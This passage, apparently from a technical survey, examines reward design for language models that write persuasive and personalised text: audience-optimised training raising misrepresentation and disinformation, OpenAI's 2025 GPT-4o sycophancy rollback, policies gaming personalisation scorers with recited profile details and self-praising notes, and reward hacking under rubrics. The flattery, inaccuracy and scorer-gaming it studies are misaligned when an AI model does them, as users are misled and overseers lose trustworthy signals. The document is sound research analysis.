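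The model wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics products, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. The model wrote two versions for each of the 1,024 training items in each task. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people, who commented on both versions and chose one. Their personas came from a dialogue dataset and included film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

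El and Zou trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using two methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member said about the two versions. Neither method uses the reinforcement learning loop described earlier or a KL penalty, but both push the model towards what the audience prefers.

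The trained models then competed against their original versions on 1,024 new items per task, where 50% would be a tie. In sales, Llama won 56.3% of the audience's choices after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback, while Qwen stayed close to 50% with either method. The trained models won 52.4% to 54.9% of votes in the elections task and 52.4% to 57.5% of likes in the social media task.

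GPT-4o checked the texts for several kinds of harm. The table shows the share of texts it flagged, averaged over three checks, with the relative change from the original model in brackets.

| Harm | Model | Original | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
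| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
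| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

The labels cover some fairly mild behaviour. "Disinformation" means that a text contains a number or quantitative claim that isn't in its source, as when a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 and the article said at least 78. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back". One example of misrepresentation is a pitch that called a watch case silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on 20 texts for each kind of harm. Agreement was good except on unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten cases people identified.

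The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. That rise is small in absolute terms, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. The two figures also come from different training runs. Llama's 6.3-point gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. The abstract's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

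The 14.0% average increase is also fragile because it comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three checks, in which Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 1.76% before text feedback to 2.73% after. In the other two checks, the rate was 2.54% both before and after.

Other results are much firmer. Text feedback raised the share of Qwen's social media posts with unsupported numbers from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from 17 to about 49 posts in 1,024, and all three checks agreed closely. But Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts became more popular. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often while gaining almost nothing, so the harm doesn't closely follow the competitive gain.

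El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographics (age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence) instead of biographies. The trained models again beat the originals on every task, but harm fell in 7 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every run with either audience, while the results for the other harms depended on which audience was judging.

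Human judgements support the gain in appeal. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The significance test somewhat overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them.

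GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3% of Llama's sales pitches for misrepresentation, so most of the six-point gain must have come from something in the writing other than misrepresentation that GPT-4o could detect. This fits the finding from the political conversations that inaccuracy accompanies persuasion without causing it. It also makes the study a better argument for adding a precision score than for giving up on appeal, because a claim checker can catch errors like an invented death toll.

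### Whether the other scores can hold appeal in check

A precision score helps less when a text leaves facts out, as the *X-Men Origins* pitch does with reviews. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where no clear line separates rational persuasion from manipulation. Mentioning drawbacks rarely makes a pitch more convincing, so an appeal scorer will tend to reward leaving them out, and none of the film recommender's other three scores penalises the omission.

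Appeal can also make up for lost precision in the joint reward. Jeong and colleagues gave appeal a weight of 0.1 and precision a weight of 2.0, so a pitch needs five more points of appeal to offset a fall of 0.25 in precision. Each point of appeal therefore offsets only a small loss of precision, but the appeal score has no upper limit.

When the balance between rewards shifts, a model can become markedly sycophantic. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that had this effect on GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

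OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

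OpenAI gave no weights, but invented numbers show how such a shift can work. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer two points above the frank one. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings a weight of 0.2, the frank answer's combined score is 0.6 points higher. If the ratings' weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

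These ratings came from people rather than an AI, and they measured whether a user liked a reply, not whether a pitch convinced anyone. They have a similar weakness, though, because a thumbs-up records a user's reaction at the time, before they could find out whether the advice was good.

The checks before release had much the same weakness. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare results. Those users seemed to like the model, but the tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking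 launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

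## Personalisation: whether a text fits its reader

A pitch can be accurate and convincing and still be wrong for the person reading it. The appeal scorer can't detect this because it has no information about the reader. Jeong and colleagues call personalisation "perhaps the foremost criterion" for a recommender that writes text, and two of their four scorers address it. The personalisation scorer estimates how well a pitch fits a particular user, and the preference-relevance scorer measures how similar the pitch is to a written description of that user's tastes.

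### The two scorers in the film recommender

The personalisation scorer takes a pitch, the user's vector and the film's vector. One option was to train it to predict, from the pitch, how highly the user would rate the film. Jeong and colleagues point out that this assumes the text alone is enough to predict the rating. The alternative was to fit a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons, which PaLM2-L supplied in two ways:

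1. It received an existing pitch and a user's written profile, with an instruction to "immensely improve it to be more convincing to the user". The rewritten pitch automatically counted as more personalised than the original.
2. It received a profile and two rewritten pitches, explained which was "more customized and convincing to the user", and named its choice.

Both prompts define a personalised pitch partly as a convincing one, so personalisation overlaps with appeal. A recommendation such as "You disliked the last three superhero films you rated, so you may want to skip this one" is highly personal, but it would probably lose both kinds of comparison. The overlap may help explain why the version trained on personalisation alone also got the highest appeal score in the experiment.

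The automatic pairs also let a scorer ignore the user's vector. Both pitches in a pair are for the same user and one is always a rewrite, so the scorer can pick the winner by detecting signs of rewriting, such as an opening addressed to "you" or stronger praise. To prevent this, the training data would need pairs that compare a pitch written for this user with an equally polished one written for somebody else. The second kind of comparison could provide such pairs, but the paper doesn't say whether the two rewritten pitches were for different users.

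Preference relevance is more mechanical. An encoder, a model that turns text into a vector, processes the film description, the pitch and each statement in the user's profile. The scorer then compares vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The method first ranks the profile statements by their similarity to the film description, to find the ones that matter for this film. It then averages the pitch's similarity to those statements. For *Frozen*, the nearest statements might be that the viewer likes films that have "a strong emotional impact" and are "visually appealing". If the pitch has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to these, it scores 0.7. The researchers then trained a reward model to reproduce these averages.

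Cosine similarity tends to reflect what two sentences are about more than whether they agree. Suppose a viewer dislikes predictable films. "Some critics found it predictable" and "it is never predictable" are both about predictability, so they may score about the same for similarity to that preference, although only the first is faithful to the film's description.

### Four things a score may measure

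"Fit" can mean several things, some much easier to check than others. For example, the pitch for *Terminator 2* begins "If you like dark, psychological thrillers with strong visuals and a unique aesthetic" and promises that such a viewer will love the film.

| What a score may measure | What a check needs | The *Terminator 2* pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the profile | The pitch and the profile | Does very well |
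| Choosing relevant facts | The film description as well | Does poorly |
| Predicting what the user will value | The user's later choice or rating | Unknown |
| The user's own satisfaction | An answer from the user | Unknown |

The opening closely follows the profile, which describes someone who likes dark, visually unique films that explore psychology. But *Terminator 2* is a science-fiction action film, so "psychological thriller" fits the profile better than the film. The choice of facts is even weaker. This viewer is supposed to like complex, thought-provoking films, but the pitch leaves out the complaints in the film's description about a lack of character development. Instead, it praises the non-stop action, which is not in the profile.

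The policy receives the user only as a vector, but it can reproduce the user's written profile, probably because its earlier training included writing out profiles from vectors. The two scorers then rewarded it for putting phrases from the profile in the pitch.

Whether the user will value the film depends mostly on the recommender's choice, not on the wording of the pitch. The human evaluation also reveals little about whether a pitch fits its reader. Jeong and colleagues hired 100 raters, showed them a plot, a viewer's profile and a pitch, and asked how far they agreed that the pitch "is personalized to the viewer's preference profile". The raters knew the viewer only through ten or so sentences that PaLM2-L had inferred from a handful of ratings. These inferences can be poor. The profile on the sample form calls the viewer a fan of historical films because they liked *JFK*, and a fan of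 Steven Spielberg because he directed *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and *JFK*, although *JFK* was directed by Oliver Stone. A pitch that emphasised Spielberg's style would have earned a high rating for matching a taste that the viewer may not have.

### How well judges recognise a good fit

Later work suggests that judges readily give high personalisation scores to text that only appears personalised. *APM* (2026) tested a model that had to write as if it knew the user well, without any information about them. The judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, gave these responses higher personalisation scores. It also scored a 27-billion-parameter model 16% to 30% higher than a 0.8-billion-parameter one when neither had any information about the user, so the scores partly reflected better writing.

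Trained reward models don't solve the problem. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that several reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Stronger prompted judges, including GPT-5.4, did about as well. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how well any single judge could do. The paper concludes that the user should ideally be the judge.

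*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked users to read research reports written for them and say which parts they liked. Four judges then saw the same material, with six worked examples, and predicted the users' verdicts. The test set had two liked outputs for each disliked one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) also bases its evaluator on satisfaction ratings from a chatbot's original users instead of simulated ones.

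Results differ when the judge has a list of what the user wants. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge with such a list agreed with human raters on which response was better in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs, and contradicted them in only nine. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because the raters worked from the same lists and the pairs were easy. The raters gave the better responses an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. The result shows that a judge can apply a personal list well, but not how to get a good list.

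### Deducting points for recited details

One remedy is to penalise recitation. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy against an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and got long, superficially personal answers. The policy learned to add a closing note describing how well the answer took the user's background into account.

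The main example is Xiaoling, a robotics manager who wants a hotel restaurant with light meals during an exhibition in Shanghai. The answer uses her name, mentions her job and her Tesla Model Y, and compares a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors. It ends with a note about its own thoroughness.

The replacement scorer writes a critique and then gives three scores from −5 to 5, for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The personalisation scale has an unusual order at the lower end:

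- An answer that should have used personal information but didn't gets −1.
- One that forces in unrelated personal details gets −2.
- One that piles up irrelevant details or strange metaphors gets −3 to −5.

A text also loses points for particular habits, including 3 for listing everything known about the user. A text that says nothing personal therefore scores higher than one that recites the profile, whereas a scorer that rewards mentions of the profile would reverse this ranking.

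The total weights helpfulness at 0.35, personalisation at 0.40 and naturalness at 0.25. Suppose a recital like the one for Xiaoling scores 1 for helpfulness, −4 for personalisation and −2 for naturalness. Its total is 0.35 − 1.60 − 0.50 = −1.75. A plain, impersonal answer that scores 2, −1 and 2, in the same order, gets 0.70 − 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.80.

The policy also uses the critique to revise its answer, and the training batch includes both versions. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy, with win rates against GPT-4o corrected for length.

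| Scorer used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 51.8% | 995 tokens |
| Critique and three scores | 59.5% | 409 tokens |
| Critique and three scores, with revised answers | 64.1% | 447 tokens |

Before they were used to train a policy, the two kinds of scorer looked almost equally good. On a fixed set of human-labelled comparisons, the 14-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry scorer picked the better answer 78.7% of the time, and the critique scorer of the same size did so 80.6% of the time. This small gap was little indication of how differently they would behave once a policy was trained to maximise their scores.

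I would be wrong to credit the critique with all of the improvement, however.

The new scorer's prompt includes a recommended length of 300 to 400 tokens and a penalty for unnecessary length, so the shorter answers are partly due to explicit rules. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of such rules from those of writing a critique or scoring three qualities.

The revised answer for Xiaoling drops her name, job and car. It suggests two restaurants with light meals and good coffee, both supposedly within five minutes' walk of the exhibition centre and one with a view of the Huangpu River skyline. The centre is in the west of Shanghai, more than ten kilometres from that skyline. The personalisation improved, but the scorer had no source to check the facts against.

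### Scoring what the user asked for

Another approach gives the judge better evidence about the user. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) uses questions that come with the asker's own account of what they wanted to know. Each question has a list of aspects that a good answer for this person should cover. A judge scores each aspect 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 2, 1, 0 and 2 on four aspects gets a reward of (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1)/4, or about 0.63.

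Mentioning the user earns no reward here unless it helps the answer cover an aspect. The policy learns when to search the user's earlier questions. When asked how many papers a postdoc should publish, it searched for the user's field and found an old question about jobs for mathematics graduates. It then gave a typical figure for mathematics, without flattering the user or reciting their history.

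A 7-billion-parameter policy trained in this way scored 0.526, compared with 0.469 for the best rival method and 0.378 without personalisation. The same judge model supplied the training reward and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from fitting that judge's biases.

Amirizaniani and colleagues also wanted the policy to use personal information only when it helps. They generated an impersonal answer to each question and subtracted its reward when computing the advantage:

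$$A_i = \frac{r_i - r_{\text{impersonal}} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Adding this term raised the score from 0.474 to 0.526, but the printed formula doesn't have the effect described. If two personalised answers earn 0.4 and 0.6 and the impersonal one earns 0.3, the advantages are −4 and −2, even though both personalised answers earned more than the impersonal one. The term lowers every advantage in the group by the same amount, so it gives no signal about which answers made good use of the profile. Either the formula has a misprint or the gain has some other cause.

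Real ratings are a harder test. In *SUMFORU*, Feng and Jiang (2025) trained a model to summarise Amazon reviews for a particular shopper and to predict, on a scale of 1 to 10, how well the product would suit them. They could compare the prediction with the shopper's own rating. They first trained the model to imitate a larger one, then used reinforcement learning on a judge's comparisons.

| Measure | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
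|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the shopper's profile, scored by the training judge | 0.235 | 0.551 | 0.892 |
| Fit to the shopper's profile, scored by another judge | 0.497 | 0.452 | 0.620 |
| Rank correlation between predicted suitability and actual rating | 0.423 | 0.558 | 0.563 |

Reinforcement learning greatly increased the apparent fit, especially when rated by the judge that had supervised it, but it hardly improved predictions of what shoppers thought of the product. Nearly all of the improvement in prediction came from imitation, where the larger model had an advantage because it had been given the shopper's own review of the product. Information from the real person seems to have helped more than a judge's rating of how well the text matched a written profile.

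For writing assistants, fit can mean sounding like the user. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that reads one sample of a person's writing, reasons about its style, and scores two new texts for similarity. The correct choice was another text by the same author, or the sample itself with a few synonyms swapped. The wrong one came from a different author or from a language model, in the hardest cases one imitating the author's style. The 7-billion-parameter version chose correctly 93.8% and 94.6% of the time on two collections of writing, and 92.3% on kinds of text it had not seen in training. Three general-purpose reward models scored below 70%.

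These figures are high partly because the question of who wrote a text has a right answer. But recognising how a person writes isn't enough to tell what will satisfy them. Somebody who writes rambling emails may want an assistant that writes short ones, and a viewer's prose style is a poor guide to which films they enjoy.

### One reward for everyone, or one for each person

Most reward models, including the film recommender's appeal scorer, give a text the same score regardless of who reads it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question with two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. A model that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while a model that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about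 half the time.

Training tends to push towards the first outcome, even when opinion is almost evenly split. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to a 51–49 split gives the two answers rewards that differ by only 0.04. But the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies the starting model's odds of the more popular answer by $e^{0.04/\beta}$. If the starting model writes both equally often, a $\beta$ of 0.04 makes the more popular answer 73% likely, and a $\beta$ of 0.01 makes it 98% likely.

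*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) proves that when a shared reward model averages the preferences of two groups, the minority loses more. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A with probability 0.9 and the other 30% do so with probability 0.2. The model learns the average, 0.69, which is 0.21 from the majority's preference and 0.49 from the minority's. If the majority grows to 90%, the average becomes 0.83 and the minority's gap widens to 0.63. The paper accepts that a shared reward may be reasonable for qualities such as factuality and safety, where people mostly want the same thing. The objection to averaging therefore applies much more strongly to a single appeal score than to a single precision score.

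The alternative from Barreto and colleagues resembles the vectors of collaborative filtering. A shared network computes a list of features $\phi$ for each response, and each person $h$ has a list of weights $w_h$:

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot w_h$$

If the features were detail and humour, pitch A might have values of 2 and 1, and pitch B values of 1 and 3. For a reader with a weight of 1 for detail and 0.2 for humour, A scores 2.2 and B scores 1.6. With the weights swapped, A scores 1.4 and B scores 3.2. The real features have no such labels. The network learns them from comparisons, each marked with an anonymous code for the person who made it. For a new user, only the weights need fitting, and 30 ranked pairs are enough to do this well.

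This design needs many different raters, and the theory shows why. With $m$ raters who each judge $n$ pairs, the bound on the error for a given model is, for large $m$, roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}$$

where $W$ is the variation in the model's errors within one person's judgements and $B$ is the variation between people. More judgements per person reduce only the $W$ term. Take $W = 0.2$ and $B = 0.05$, and start with 100 raters who judge 10 pairs each. Collecting ten times as many judgements from the same people lowers the bound by 14%. Spreading the original 1,000 judgements over 1,000 people lowers it by 40%.

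The evidence for the method comes mostly from simulated users. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as length and number of adverbs, and had each simulated user like or dislike each one. With 10 ranked examples from a new user, the method predicted that user's preferences about 70% of the time, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. The simulated preferences fit the method's assumptions unusually well because they were weighted sums of features. In a further test, existing reward models stood in for groups of real people, and the method matched or beat a shared reward model in most cases.

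When people agree, the extra flexibility may mean that the model needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Users also have to rank some pairs of responses before the model can adapt to them. However, the policy does not have to be retrained for each person. In one experiment, the adapted reward model chose the best of up to 40 ready-made responses, and its advantage over the shared model grew with the number of candidates.

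A designer who uses personal weights must also decide which criteria should be personal. If a user's rankings favour flattering falsehoods, a reward fitted to those rankings will too. Barreto and colleagues note that their design makes it easy to add features for agreed standards such as factuality and safety. A designer could give those features the same fixed weight for every user and let the weights vary only for things like humour, length and detail.

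## Separate scorers, or one judge with a list of criteria

The film recommender has a separate scorer for each of its four qualities, and each scorer needed its own data and training. Much recent work instead uses a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. Adding a criterion to a rubric means writing another sentence rather than collecting more comparisons and training another model. However, a small trained scorer takes less compute to run than a judge.

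### A rubric for one pitch

Suppose someone requests a short pitch for *Frozen*, for a viewer who loves striking visuals and dislikes predictable plots. The film description mentions complaints that the story is predictable. Two invented pitches show how a five-item rubric might work:

- Pitch A: "Two sisters, a kingdom frozen by accident and dazzling ice everywhere. You'll never guess how it ends."
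- Pitch B: "Elsa accidentally freezes her kingdom. The ice looks superb, but some critics found the story predictable."

| Criterion | Quality | Weight | Pitch A | Pitch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no claim about the story that the description doesn't support | Precision | 4 | No | Yes |
| Makes the reader curious about the sisters | Appeal | 3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the film's visual style | Personalisation | 2 | Yes | Yes |
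| Warns that the story may feel predictable | Personalisation | 2 | No | Yes |
| Calls the story surprising | Precision | −3 | Yes | No |

The last criterion describes a fault, so its weight is negative. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that allows for such criteria and keeps the reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

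Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A text earns $w_k$ points for meeting a criterion with a positive weight, and $|w_k|$ points for avoiding a fault with a negative weight. The reward is the text's points divided by 14, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Pitch A earns 3 + 2 = 5 points, a reward of 0.36, and pitch B earns 4 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 11 points, a reward of 0.79.

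This rubric wrongly scores an empty pitch above pitch A. The empty pitch makes no unsupported claims and doesn't call the story surprising, so it earns 7 points and a reward of 0.50. If the first criterion required a correct account of the plot instead, the empty pitch would get only 0.21.

The rubric also caps appeal at 3 of 14 points, whereas the film recommender's appeal score had no upper limit. The drawback is that once the judge has answered yes, making a pitch more appealing doesn't raise its score.

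Yes/no checks also produce many ties. Five equally weighted criteria allow only six totals, so a group of 16 responses must contain some ties. If all 16 tie, GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. The formula works as well with graded scores, such as 0.5 for a half-met criterion, but the judge then has to make finer distinctions, and some of the differences in its scores will be noise.

A judge can check one criterion per call or the whole list at once. *RubricEval* (2026) finds separate calls more reliable, probably because a judge that checks many items at once is more likely to overlook some. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also favours separate calls, but because of the halo effect, in which a strong impression of one quality influences verdicts on the others. For example, a judge might pass a pitch on accuracy because its opening is appealing. However, separate calls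 are expensive, since checking 16 responses to a single prompt against eight criteria takes 128 calls.

### Fixed criteria and criteria for each prompt

The four qualities in the film recommender were the same for every user and film. Most of the criteria in the *Frozen* rubric make sense only for that request, so training a scorer for each would be impractical, but a judge can check them because it only has to read them.

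Experts can write such criteria. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, comes with about 48,000 criteria from physicians. That is too slow and costly for most training data, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models do most of the writing. For about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, a model read the question and a reference answer, then wrote a list of criteria that it labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The lists had 7.5 criteria on average. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and compared several rewards:

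- The judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.
- The judge checks the same four general criteria for every question, such as whether the answer is correct and concise.
- The judge checks the criteria for that question, and a weighted sum of its verdicts gives the reward.
- The judge reads the criteria for that question and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

The overall rating with a question-specific rubric did best. In relative terms, its scores were up to 31% higher than the rubric-free rating's on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The four general criteria did worse because they missed what particular questions required.

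HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so this test favours policies trained with rubrics. The multiple-choice questions have known answers, so the 7% gain on them is more reliable evidence than the 31% gain on HealthBench.

One overall rating beat a sum of separate verdicts, even though separate verdicts are more reliable. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that hand-set weights are brittle. An overall rating can also give partial credit, which a yes/no check can't.

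A further experiment compared authors. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

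The model did about as well as the physicians, but only when it had a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubric was hardly better than showing the judge the reference answer. That matters for appeal and personalisation, because there is no expert-approved ideal pitch of *Frozen* for a given viewer.

Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues think the pitfalls did not help because models are poor at anticipating the mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may be another reason. One medical pitfall begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a fault, while a science pitfall says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, which describes a virtue. Both have a weight of −1 in the published examples. The training runs gave all pitfalls a positive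 weight, but with either sign, a judge that applied both literally would reward the wrong behaviour on one of them.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a way to catch weak criteria before training. The method mixes a rubric's criteria with impostors, including general statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring subject, and scores each for relevance to the task. If the real criteria don't score clearly higher than the impostors, the rubric is too generic.

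Rubrics may also suit some judges better than others. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better of two medical answers, and helped small judges most. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges on the work of research agents, finds that rubrics greatly help judges of final answers, but warns that the extra structure can become noise for a judge that struggles with long inputs. A film pitch is short, so the medical result is probably the better guide.

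### A small scorer for each principle

When the criteria are the same for every prompt, separate scorers are still practical. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained one for each principle on a list that included factuality, empathy, conciseness and sycophancy (the paper gives the number of principles as 12 but lists 13). GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on one principle at a time and was told to ignore their other qualities. Williams trained a reward model on each set of verdicts, then fitted weights so that the combined score predicted people's overall preferences.

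The combination predicted those preferences better than a single reward model did. A set of scorers built on GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than one general scorer built on Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. This is probably because narrow questions are easier. Most scorers learned their own principle much better than a general scorer learned overall preference.

Separate scorers also improved the policies. Crowdworkers chatted with two versions of Llama-2-7B and strongly preferred the one trained on separate scorers. A version trained on the small GPT-2 scorers did as well as one trained on a single Llama scorer. But the advantage shrank as the policies grew, and none had more than 7 billion parameters, so it may be small for current models. The choice of rule for combining the scores made no clear difference.

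Separate scores also make it easier to see what the training data rewards. The sycophancy scorer was the only one with a negative weight, because the responses people preferred tended to be more sycophantic. A single reward model would have learned this preference without anyone noticing. Williams points out that a designer can set that weight to zero, or make it positive, without collecting new feedback. Doing so slightly lowered the match with the preference data, as one would expect if the data favours flattery.

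*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a design halfway between separate scorers and a judge. A large judge rates responses on ten safety rules, and a single reward model learns to produce all ten ratings at once. Rules whose ratings spread almost evenly over the scale get less weight because they were worse at predicting which response people preferred.

A joint reward can also combine methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and the combination worked better than either alone. For a film pitch, an entailment classifier could score precision while a judge checks the criteria specific to that viewer.

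### When two criteria are distinct

Separate scores are useful only if they measure separate things. In the *Frozen* rubric, the sentence "You'll never guess how it ends" makes pitch A lose both the 4 points for supported claims and the 3 points for not calling the story surprising, which together are half of the available reward.

This may be what the designer wants, since the false promise is especially bad for a viewer who dislikes predictable films. When criteria overlap, whatever they share gets extra weight. That extra weight does harm when nobody intended it, as may have happened with appeal and personalisation in the film recommender.

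One way to test whether two criteria are distinct is to look for a text that meets one and fails the other. A pitch can mention the visuals without warning about the plot, so those criteria are distinct. But "is concise" and "avoids unnecessary verbosity" would get the same verdict on almost any text.

One statistical test of whether two criteria are distinct is to score many texts on both and see how closely the scores correlate. But scores can correlate because the criteria mean the same thing, because a judge's impression of a text affects both scores (the halo effect), or because good writers do well on both. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring by 12 judges, found average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between scores for different traits. Most of that reflected real differences between essays. On a measure that tries to isolate the halo effect, the average was 0.26,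 within the range for human raters.

Training can also change the correlation between two criteria. Among ordinary pitches, accurate ones may tend to be appealing because both qualities take skill. But a policy that learns to copy the film description will score highly on precision and poorly on appeal, and the correlation will disappear. Both criteria may therefore be necessary during training even if one looked redundant beforehand.

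### Splitting broad criteria and removing overlap

In the Meta study *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to fix overlapping and missing criteria automatically. They first show that a careless rubric can make a judge less accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% with one it wrote from the prompt alone.

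Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria for distracting the judge, but ties probably contribute too. Under their rule, the judge prefers a response only if its total is higher, so two responses that pass the same general checks tie. If a tie counts as an error, a vague rubric can easily do worse than guessing.

Their method refines the rubric for each prompt in a loop:

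1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones.
3. One filter discards criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. Another discards criteria that contradict an existing one or share roughly 70% or more of its meaning.
4. The loop stops when the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

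The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and accuracy rose to 70.0% with equal weights. Weights that account for correlation raised it to 73.3%.

The mathematics behind the weights shows why adding similar criteria helps so little. Suppose there are $m$ equally informative criteria, and the errors in any two of their verdicts have correlation $\rho$. The bound on the judge's error rate then depends on the number of criteria only through

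$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

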